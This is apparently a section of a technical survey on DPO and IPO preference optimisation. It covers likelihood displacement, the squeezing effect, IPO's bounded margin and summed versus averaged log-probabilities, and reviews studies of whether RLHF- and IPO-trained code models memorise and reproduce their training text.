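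This sharing can limit the memorisation of an unusual label early in training, but the effect weakens as training continues. Suppose 100 nearly identical prompts have the same two possible answers, and labellers chose the first answer for 99 of them and the second for one, perhaps by mistake. At the start every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the 99 easily outweigh the odd one. Once the policy has learned the common rule and the 99 pairs have reached βh = 5, each has a weight of 0.0067, for a total of 0.66. The odd pair is then at about βh = −5 and has a weight of 0.993, more than all the others combined. If anything in its prompt distinguishes it from the others, further training can raise its margin without lowering theirs, and the policy will have memorised the unusual label. Stopping after one or two epochs may therefore matter more for the exceptions in a dataset than for its typical pairs.

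### How the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In the earlier landlord example, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 4, to −36, and the rejected response's fell by 56, giving a margin of 60. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 20, to −60, and the rejected response's by 80, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the policy would be about 26 billion times less likely to produce the chosen response than in the original example.

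Feng and colleagues argue that DPO must work mainly by suppressing the rejected response. They treat the ratio of each response's probability to its probability under the reference model as a free variable. The loss's sensitivity to the chosen response's ratio is then e⁻ʰ times its sensitivity to the rejected response's ratio, or under 1% at h = 5. This asymmetry depends heavily on the choice of variables. In terms of log-probabilities, which appear in the gradient above, the two pushes are equally strong. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments, and in their analysis the chosen response's probability rises slowly, whereas in practice it often falls.

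Several groups reported such falls in 2024. Pal and colleagues suggested in *Smaug* that the cause was pairs with nearly identical wording. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and shows that it occurs even with a single pair of one-token responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees, and assigned each prompt a preferred and a rejected answer, such as "Yes" over "No". After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each combination of answers.

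In every run by Razin and colleagues, the preferred answer's probability dropped by at least 21 percentage points at some stage. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 99% to a low of 3%, while other spellings such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. They found similar results with IPO, and with models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

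As the policy here trained repeatedly on one pair, it fitted the label increasingly well but became less likely to reproduce the chosen answer, even though such repetition should be the easiest way to make a model memorise a pair.

The cause is how language models compute probabilities. A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the context. If DPO could change each token's score independently, every small step on a one-token pair would raise the chosen token's probability. But all tokens share the hidden vector, and DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

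An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are fixed at (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 2). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, 2), and any move in that direction raises the score of "Yes" twice as much as that of "No". If the model starts at 90% for "No" and 5% for each of the others, then when the margin reaches 8, "Never" has almost vanished, but "No" has fallen to 25% and "Yes" has risen to 75%. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.31, so training continues in the same direction.

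Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token falls faster the more its vector resembles the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two. For longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter too. Writing s_w and s_l for the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, they score each pair by

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

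A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of the chosen responses fell, for every model. This probability fell severely in the subsets with the highest scores and rose in those with low scores. Results on the other dataset were similar. Similarity of wording, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls. When Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by edit distance instead, the average chosen response became more likely in almost every subset.

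Displacement affects pairs whose responses the model represents as similar, so it does not protect all the text in a preference dataset from memorisation. When the two responses are clearly different, DPO can make the chosen one more likely, and the model can still memorise its text.

Displacement can also worsen behaviour on the training prompts. Razin and colleagues collected unsafe prompts, generated two responses to each from the model they were about to train, and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was often raising one refusal relative to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

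### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland described one way this happens, which they named the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises their finding as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

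A step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If three tokens have probabilities of about 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rejected token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a step of size 1 adds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three scores. Their probabilities become 68%, 25% and 7%, so only the most likely token gains probability, even though the rejected token had almost none to lose. When each response is a single token, raising the chosen token's log-probability cancels this side effect. In longer responses, the two updates apply in different contexts, so they cancel only partly.

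*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to the push against rejected responses, which makes errors grow rapidly along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds the effect harmful when the rejected responses come from another source and already have very low probability under the policy. The effect is weaker when the policy generated the responses itself. The same work reduces the effect by extending the training data before DPO, so that the rejected responses are more likely when DPO begins.

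Squeezing could worsen verbatim memorisation if supervised fine-tuning has already made a training response the policy's most likely answer to a prompt. DPO on unlikely rejected responses could then concentrate still more probability on that response, and the policy would reproduce text it had memorised before DPO started. None of these works tests for this.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also describes an argument that DPO must lower the probability of chosen responses. In the simplest case, the chosen responses come from the same distribution as the reference model's responses. The average change in the log-probability of chosen responses is then −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. But this average is over every response the source could supply, and a training set contains only some of them. A policy could raise the probability of the few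 thousand chosen responses it trained on while lowering that of unseen ones, which would be a sign of memorisation.

### When DPO generalises from a finite set of pairs

Im and Li prove that DPO can rank unseen pairs correctly if the data has enough structure. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters for each of K concepts, such as statements that express risk aversion and statements that express the opposite. Each cluster has its own fixed preference and contains Q training prompts. Their guarantee applies early in training, when βh lies between about 0.03 and 1.1 on every training pair, so the policy's implied preference never exceeds 75%. At that stage the policy has learned the clusters' rules but has had little opportunity to memorise exceptions, and the assumed data contains none.

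The guarantee is weak in numerical terms. The simplified version of their bound on the share of unseen pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

Even with a single concept, this bound falls below 100% only when each cluster contains about 5.6 billion prompts. Im and Li give a tighter bound in an appendix, but the theory is mainly useful for its qualitative prediction that margins grow more slowly when the data covers more concepts. They tested this by fine-tuning all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on between 1 and 16 personas. With more personas, margins grew more slowly on both training and unseen statements.

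Lowering the probability of rejected responses may help generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this effect from that of raising the probability of chosen responses, and measures how each moves the model towards a set of target behaviours. Raising the chosen responses caused most of the movement. Lowering the rejected ones had no clear effect on behaviour within the training distribution, but it did affect behaviour outside that distribution late in training. The paper tentatively suggests that this contributes to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

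Wills and colleagues ask how well DPO can do when people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, so under the model, the odds for A over C must be 16 to 1, or 94%. If only 80% prefer A to C, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure the average mismatch and show that, as long as preferences and scores stay away from certainty, it sets a minimum error that a larger network cannot remove.

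This limit applies to what DPO can learn about people's preferences in general, but it need not stop a policy from fitting its training pairs. If each prompt has only one pair, no three comparisons in the training data can conflict, so a sufficiently flexible policy can fit every label.

For finite data, Wills and colleagues bound the expected loss by the sum of four terms, for the size of the network, the mismatch with Bradley–Terry, the flexibility of the class of scores, and chance variation in the sample. They cap the scores to prove this, which also rules out infinite margins. With 100,000 pairs and scores capped at ±5, which allows margins of up to 100 at β = 0.1, the term for chance variation is about 0.086 at 95% confidence. Even if the other three terms were zero, the bound would guarantee only that the policy's ranking accuracy on new pairs is within 41 percentage points of the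 best possible. This accuracy is how often the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the other one. Wills and colleagues note that both responses can lose probability even when this accuracy is high.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimisation, if the policy has too few parameters to represent the true rewards. DPO then fits the closest rewards that the policy can represent, and which rewards are closest depends on which responses the labellers compared most often.

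In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, starting at θ = 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to favour the first, which necessarily lowers the probability of the second, the best of the three. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, the probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to about 30.1%, and the average reward drops slightly below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average. The example assumes unlimited data, so the policy has not overfitted. A fall in the probability of a preferred response is therefore not in itself evidence of memorisation.

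Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds to the DPO loss a trainable number for each response in the training data, with a penalty that restricts how these numbers can vary. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Because the added numbers are tied to individual training responses and are not part of the finished policy, they might absorb some of what is peculiar to each pair and keep it out of the policy. Gopalan and colleagues designed them for a different purpose and compare accuracy on test questions, not on the training pairs, so their results do not show whether this happens.

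## How IPO's squared loss limits the fit

Under DPO, a pair with a single label has no finite best margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to give it one. They start from a general objective called ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), which covers RLHF, DPO and IPO as special cases. For a prompt x, the best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^{*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

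Here μ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, p\* is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as that share rises. The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with an average of Ψ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,g(y)/\tau},\qquad g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^{*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

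DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the logit, log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logit of p\*(y ≻ y′) is r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) equals r(y) minus the average reward of the dataset's responses. That average is the same for every y, so normalising the probabilities cancels it and leaves the best policy for RLHF and DPO.

DPO's margin is unbounded because the logit has no upper limit. Raising a response's support from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the logit, as much as raising support from 50% to 91%.

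IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so g(y) is the response's average win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as the RLHF objective with the win rate against the reference model's responses as the reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the best policy's margin between any two responses cannot exceed 1/τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes IPO's resistance to over-optimisation to its bounded preference, which cannot grow until it outweighs the KL penalty, as DPO's implicit reward can.

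Win rates are defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, but they depend on which answers are compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the best IPO policy as an explicit function of people's preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution μ. A mediocre answer to the landlord question could have a high win rate, and therefore get a higher probability, if the dataset mostly compared it with worse answers.

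### From win rates to a target margin

Taking logarithms of the solution for two responses gives the margin that the best policy should have between them:

$$h(y,y')=\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\tau}$$

Training can't directly minimise the squared difference between the two sides because the win rates are unknown. The dataset has only a label I for each pair, which is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (h − I/τ)² leads to the same policy. For any particular pair, I is a poor estimate of the difference in win rates, but the errors cancel on average because h is the difference between two terms, one for each response, and both responses are drawn independently from μ. The responses are no longer independent draws from μ when developers take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model.

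Each pair counts twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and h should equal 1/τ. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and h should equal 0. Averaging the two gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

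### The landlord pair under IPO

The gradient of this loss contains the same bracket as DPO's:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=-2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-h\Big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Only the factor in front differs. It shrinks linearly as the margin grows, reaches zero at the target and then changes sign. The target is 5 when τ = 0.1 and 50 when τ = 0.01. The table gives the strength of the push at different margins, as a multiple of its strength at the start of training.

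| Margin h | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.01 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 30 | −5 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 50 | −9 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 60 | −11 | −0.2 | 0.005 |

With a small τ, IPO keeps pushing towards a large margin. At a margin of 30, IPO with τ = 0.01 still has 40% of its initial push, while DPO has less than 10%. The target also only restrains runs that would otherwise pass it. If a short DPO run would have ended with a margin of 3, a target of 5 makes little difference.

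In the earlier example, DPO took the landlord pair to a margin of 60. With τ = 0.1, IPO's loss at that margin would be (60 − 5)², or 3,025, compared with 25 before training. Starting from the same log-probabilities, −40 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one, IPO might instead stop at −39 and −34, where the margin is 5 and the loss is zero.

At that point the policy is still 148 times more likely to give the rejected answer than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss on the pair still favours it. The reference model here favours the rejected answer by 10, so IPO can reverse the order only if τ is below 0.05.

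IPO is also much less sensitive than DPO to a shortage of labels. If a share q of many labellers prefers the first answer, the best margin for that pair alone is (2q − 1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, this is 3 when 80% of labellers agree and 5 when all of them do. If 80% would agree but the pair has only one label, which favours the first answer, IPO's best margin rises from 3 to 5, while DPO's rises from 13.9 to infinity.

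### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options without a prompt. In the simplest case, there are two options, everyone prefers the first, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. DPO's best policy always chooses the first, whatever the value of τ (which they also use for DPO's β). IPO's best policy chooses it with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1.

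They then trained policies on comparisons sampled from a dataset in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. Each policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax function turned into probabilities. They used the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on a at every value of τ they tried, while IPO kept some on b and c when τ was large.

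The contrast depends on τ. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's exact solution for these three comparisons gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, which regularises less, the probabilities are 96%, 3% and 0.1%, so this policy is nearly deterministic too.

The training was also much longer than normal preference tuning. Each step drew nine comparisons from a set of three, so each comparison came up about 54,000 times, rather than a few. Adam also lets DPO go further, because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so DPO slows down less as its gradients shrink. The experiment confirms where the two losses eventually lead, but it doesn't show how far towards those endpoints a normal run would go.

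Two further experiments are harder to rely on. One is meant to show that DPO drives the probability of an option to zero if it never wins a comparison. But the printed dataset contains only a beating b and b beating a. Neither loss then has any gradient on the number for c, so the dataset they used was probably different. (The claim itself is sound, and c in the first experiment is an example.)

The other example has four options, one of which beats each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose that option, while DPO chose one that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. If every pair were compared equally often, however, DPO's optimum would rank options by total wins and put IPO's choice first. The difference may therefore come from how they sampled the comparisons. They left training language models to future work.

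### One target for every pair

IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, however obvious or doubtful the preference. Suppose the policy learns from other pairs that practical advice beats resignation, and this alone raises the landlord pair's margin to 20. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so the loss now pushes the margin down three times as hard as it initially pushed it up from zero.

Limiting the margins on easy pairs usefully removes the incentive to keep widening them, which Verhoeven and colleagues criticised in the Bradley–Terry loss. But if the general rule would give an easy pair a margin of 20, the policy may have to learn something specific to that pair to keep the margin down to 5. IPO would then encourage the policy to store details of pairs that it could have ranked without them.

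The policy ranks some pairs opposite to their labels, either because the pairs are difficult or because the labeller made a mistake. IPO's push on these pairs grows in proportion to the margin's distance from its target, whereas DPO's never exceeds twice its initial strength. At a margin of −20, with τ and β both at 0.1, IPO pushes with 5 times its initial strength and DPO with 1.8 times. A squared loss is therefore more sensitive than a logistic one to the labels that fit worst with the rest of the data, which are likely to include mistaken ones.

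In the earlier example, one of 100 nearly identical prompts has a label that contradicts the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the odd prompt, all 100 must share one margin. With τ = 0.1, that margin settles at 4.9 in favour of the majority, and the policy does not learn the odd label. If something distinguishes the odd prompt, the other 99 pairs stop contributing gradient once their margins reach the target of 5. The odd pair's margin is then −5, and its gradient with respect to the margin is twice what it was at the start. Further training can raise its margin to +5.

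The IPO loss reaches zero only when every training pair, including every mislabelled one, has a margin of exactly 1/(2τ), so a policy with zero loss has fitted all the labels. The finite target limits how strongly the policy favours a response because of a memorised label, but the labeller's preference is as clear from a margin of 5 as from a margin of 60.

### What the margin leaves free

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies a more basic limit. The IPO loss keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but it does not keep either probability close to its own starting value. Each of these outcomes for the landlord pair has a margin of 5 and a loss of zero when τ = 0.1:

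| Outcome | Chosen answer, log-probability | Rejected answer, log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, for comparison | −40 | −30 |
| Small changes | −39 | −34 |
| Both much less likely | −60 | −55 |
| Both much more likely | −6 | −1 |

In the bottom row, the policy gives the rejected answer word for word 37% of the time. Training on this pair alone would probably not produce this result, since the gradient pushes the probabilities of the two answers in opposite directions. But updates from other pairs, or from supervised fine-tuning on the same text, could raise both probabilities together, which the IPO loss would not penalise.

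The KL penalty in the ΨPO objective penalises drift from the reference model across every response the policy can give, but the loss that developers minimise covers only the responses in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has a unique best policy if the data can contain every response the reference model can produce. Their appendix gives an example where this condition fails, with three possible responses and data covering only two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third free, so infinitely many policies are equally good. A preference dataset usually has only two responses to a prompt, out of a vast number of possible ones.

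None of these papers calculates how much a margin of 5 contributes to reproducing a text, but a calculation with invented probabilities gives an idea. Pappu and colleagues' reproduction test provides realistic text lengths. They used a 10-token threshold to discard short targets and compared at most 64 tokens of each remaining target with the model's output. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

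Suppose every token of the chosen response starts with a probability of 30%, while a rival token has 40%, and the whole margin comes from making the chosen response more likely, in equal steps for each token.

For a 64-token response, a margin of 5 adds 0.08 to each token's log-probability. A token with a probability of 30% rises to 32%, but its rival, at about 39%, remains the most likely choice. For a 10-token line, the same margin adds 0.5 per token, which raises the token to 49% and lowers the rival to 29%. Greedy decoding then reproduces the entire line, although random sampling would produce it only about once in 1,100 attempts, up from once in 170,000.

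With τ = 0.01 and a target of 50, the probability of each token in the 64-token response would rise to 66%, so greedy decoding would reproduce the whole response.

The number of positions where the policy would have produced a different token matters more than length. In this example, making the target token the most likely one at such a position takes an increase of about 0.19 in its log-probability, so a margin of 5 is enough for about 25 positions. Code is highly predictable, and if the policy already gets 60 of the 64 tokens right, changing the other four takes a margin of less than 1. Pappu and colleagues found that models trained with IPO reproduced nearly a fifth of one set of code examples, so IPO's bounded margin does not prevent reproduction in practice.

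If IPO reaches its target only by making the rejected response less likely, as DPO can, the chosen text is no easier to extract than before training.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

These calculations assume that h uses the log-probability of the complete response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The theory requires this sum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat a response as a single action with a single probability, and neither their loss nor their algorithm divides by the number of tokens.

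TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences, offers IPO as an option in its DPO trainer. A 2024 version of the *DPO Trainer* documentation states that the IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while the DPO loss sums them. The documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the formulas in that paper do not include it.

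By August 2026, the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer mentioned averaging for IPO and did not specify whether the loss summed or averaged. It stated that the parameter β, which defaulted to 0.1, played the role of τ in IPO. The same page listed a separate version of the DPO loss that normalised by the number of tokens.

Using sums or averages changes what τ means. With sums and τ = 0.1, the target margin between the chosen and rejected responses is 5 in total. With averages, it is 5 per token, which comes to 320 in total if both responses have 64 tokens and 50 if both have 10. To get a total margin of 5 with averages, a developer would need τ = 6.4 for the 64-token responses and τ = 1 for the 10-token ones.

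With averaging, a τ of 0.1 sets a target margin of 5 per token, which is too large to stop the policy from memorising the chosen response completely. A token that starts at 30% can gain at most 1.2 in log-probability before it reaches 100%. If every token in the chosen response did this, the margin would still be 3.8 per token short of the target, and the loss would still favour a larger margin. The policy could reach the target only by also making the rejected response's tokens about 45 times less likely on average.

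Averaging also changes how IPO treats responses of different lengths. A summed target allows the same total change for a one-line answer as for a full page, so each token of the page can change much less. An averaged target allows the same change per token, so the total allowed change grows with length.

Two experiments that both report IPO with τ = 0.1 may therefore have trained under very different constraints. Pappu and colleagues give neither τ nor how they combined the tokens' log-probabilities when they describe their IPO runs, so their result cannot be matched to a particular target margin.

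## Tests of whether RLHF and IPO models reproduce their training text

Most of the direct evidence on reproduction comes from Pappu and colleagues. They trained code-completion models on the same synthetic programs in three ways (direct fine-tuning, RLHF and IPO) and counted how many targets each finished model could reproduce. They did not train a model with DPO.

### The synthetic programs

A code-completion model fills in gaps in code, so each example has a prompt, which is the code before and after the gap, and a target, which is the missing code. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 Python programs for cryptographic tasks such as encrypting a message or signing a certificate request. Every program uses a made-up library called `legitimate_crypto`, so a model is unlikely to know the code from pretraining.

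SD.Links is the subset of 2,992 programs that open a file. It tests whether a model reproduces a short piece of personal information. 1,489 of the programs contain one of the 100 invented file paths, such as `/root/private/JohnSmith`, and are labelled positive. The other 1,503 kept their original paths and are labelled negative.

The remaining programs form SD.Base, which tests whether a model reproduces ordinary code. Subtraction gives 3,562 programs, though the paper also gives the number as 3,526. The target in each program is a randomly chosen line. The researchers labelled all of SD.Base positive because they thought memorisation was most likely for text that the reward model scored highly.

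### How a completion counts as memorised

The tester gives the model a prompt and lets it write 64 tokens by greedy decoding. The score is the edit distance, which is the fewest characters to insert, delete or replace to turn this output into the target, divided by the length of the longer text. A score of 0.1 or less is a match. An example counts as memorised only if the model's output matches the target and the output of the control model, which never trained on the synthetic programs, does not.

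For example, the line `public_key.set_public_key_id("EC Public Key")` has 45 characters. If the trained model writes "My Public Key" inside the quotation marks, two characters are wrong, so the distance is 2/45, or 0.04, which is a match. If the control writes a 13-digit number there instead, its distance is 13/45, or 0.29, and the example counts as memorised. If the control also writes "My Public Key", the example does not count.

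Models often reproduce the target and then keep writing. Pappu and colleagues show an output that begins with the exact target and continues with two comments and two more lines of code. The distance between the whole output and the target is 0.82, so they slide a window of the target's length along the output and take the smallest distance, which here is 0. They also discard very short targets, as well as targets that closely resemble something in the prompt, since a model could copy those without having memorised anything.

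One of the memorised lines they print contains the number 23293746182, which a model is very unlikely to guess. However, the scoring misses memorised code that a model rewrites. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used a coding agent to run training functions and models' versions of them on about ten inputs each. A function counted as memorised if the trained model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of inputs but had dissimilar text, and a control model's version did not behave like the original. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions, depending on the model and dataset. Comparing the text alone missed over 90% of the functions that the agent flagged. These functions came from earlier stages of training, so the rates do not apply to preference data, but a test based on edit distance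 also misses rewritten code there.

### What the models reproduced

Pappu and colleagues tested direct fine-tuning and RLHF on Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, after extra pretraining on 14 billion tokens of public code. They fine-tuned one copy for 18 epochs on a mix of the synthetic programs and public Python code.

The RLHF policy started from a copy fine-tuned on public code alone, which also served as the control. A 220-million-parameter reward model was trained on the synthetic programs and public code. The policy then trained against this reward model using a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and received the prompts of the synthetic programs but not their targets.

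The IPO tests used different models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open Google models that were each trained on SD.Base and SD.Links separately. The control was the same Gemma model before IPO.

| Training method | Model | SD.Base memorised | SD.Links memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF, examples used for the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
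| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

On SD.Base, models memorised about 32 programs after RLHF and more than 600 after either direct fine-tuning or IPO. On SD.Links, IPO led to far less memorisation than direct fine-tuning. Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning, but on SD.Links RLHF and IPO differed by only about nine examples out of 1,489.

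They also interpret the Gemma results as showing a slight increase with model size. If the examples are independent, the gap between 18.2% and 19.5% is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

Repetition probably explains why the model memorised the file paths so well under direct fine-tuning. Each path appeared in about 15 programs, so the model trained on it around 270 times over 18 epochs, compared with 18 times for a typical line in SD.Base.

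The synthetic programs made up only about 2.5% of the training data for the reward model behind the RLHF figures, which could have kept memorisation low. The run described earlier, with invented file paths and a weak KL penalty, rules out that explanation for SD.Links. Pappu and colleagues trained its reward model on SD.Links alone, and even 177 epochs of reinforcement learning produced no demonstrable memorisation.

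### Larger models and other data

To see whether the RLHF result holds at a larger scale, Pappu and colleagues used Gemini Nano-1 as the reward model and the much larger Gemini Pro as the policy. They repeated the test with SD.Base; CodeXGLUE, a public code-completion dataset; and Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Very few of the reward model's training examples counted as memorised in any of the three tests.

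The two added datasets are a less demanding test than SD.Base because reinforcement learning did not use the prompts that the reward model had trained on. For Anthropic HH, the reinforcement learning prompts came from another dataset, LIMA, and for CodeXGLUE they came from a different split of the data. If the reward model had memorised the answer to a particular prompt, it therefore could not reward the policy for giving that answer to that prompt.

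The paper did not test IPO on any of these datasets. Its claim that the conclusions are robust across datasets and tasks is therefore supported for the low rate under RLHF, but not for the high rate under IPO.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

RLHF does expose the policy to the prompts, which in real preference data often contain users' own words. To test whether the policy memorises them, Pappu and colleagues trained one with the synthetic programs used only as prompts. They took prompts of at least 100 tokens, gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 50. After 70 epochs with the weakest KL penalty, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. With Gemini Pro, the rate was higher but still below 1%.

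A weaker KL penalty raised the share of memorised prompts, and so did a higher learning rate. Increasing the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the share after 14 epochs. Few developers would train for 70 epochs, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower still. The same test was not run on the IPO models, so it is unclear whether RLHF and IPO differ in how well they protect prompts from memorisation.

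### What the KL penalty does to text the model already knows

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model, which discourages it from learning new text but also preserves text the starting model had already memorised. To measure this, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the synthetic programs, then ran reinforcement learning with other data. After fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 programs in SD.Base. Between 43% and 47% of these were still memorised after reinforcement learning, and the strength of the penalty made little difference.

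The results for file paths were different. The table's middle column shows the share of completions that reproduced the paths, and the last column shows the model's score on a single-line code completion benchmark.

| KL penalty α | File paths reproduced | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.507 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 |
| 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 |

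A weak penalty removed most of the memorised paths, but it also cut the model's completion score by more than half. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be general damage, since a model that is bad at completing code will also be bad at reproducing memorised code. A developer could not use a weak penalty to protect privacy without making the model much less useful.

In their abstract, Pappu and colleagues write that examples memorised during fine-tuning mostly stay memorised after RLHF. This held for the file paths at the two stronger penalties, but fewer than half of the SD.Base examples stayed memorised at any setting. They do not explain why, even at the strongest penalty, about half of the SD.Base examples were lost while the rate for the file paths did not change. The paths had been repeated far more often, so the model may have memorised them more strongly.

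The penalty's effect on the reward model's data is harder to determine. The paper does not give the α behind the 0.9% figure. Its list of training runs gives 0.0005 and 0.25 for that policy, while the text discusses a run at 0.005 that ended up producing only `#`. The policy listed at 0.0005 had a penalty ten times weaker, yet it scored 0.711 on the completion benchmark, which a model that writes only `#` could not do. The list and the text are therefore inconsistent about what happens when the penalty is relaxed.

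Reinforcement learning can make a model memorise text that the model generates. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that models memorise false statements from the answers they generate during training, and retain them after a further epoch. Adding a KL penalty lowered the memorisation score by only 0.52 points on average. This is compatible with the low rates in the code study, because the policy there had almost no chance of generating an invented file path.

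### Whether the comparison isolates the training method

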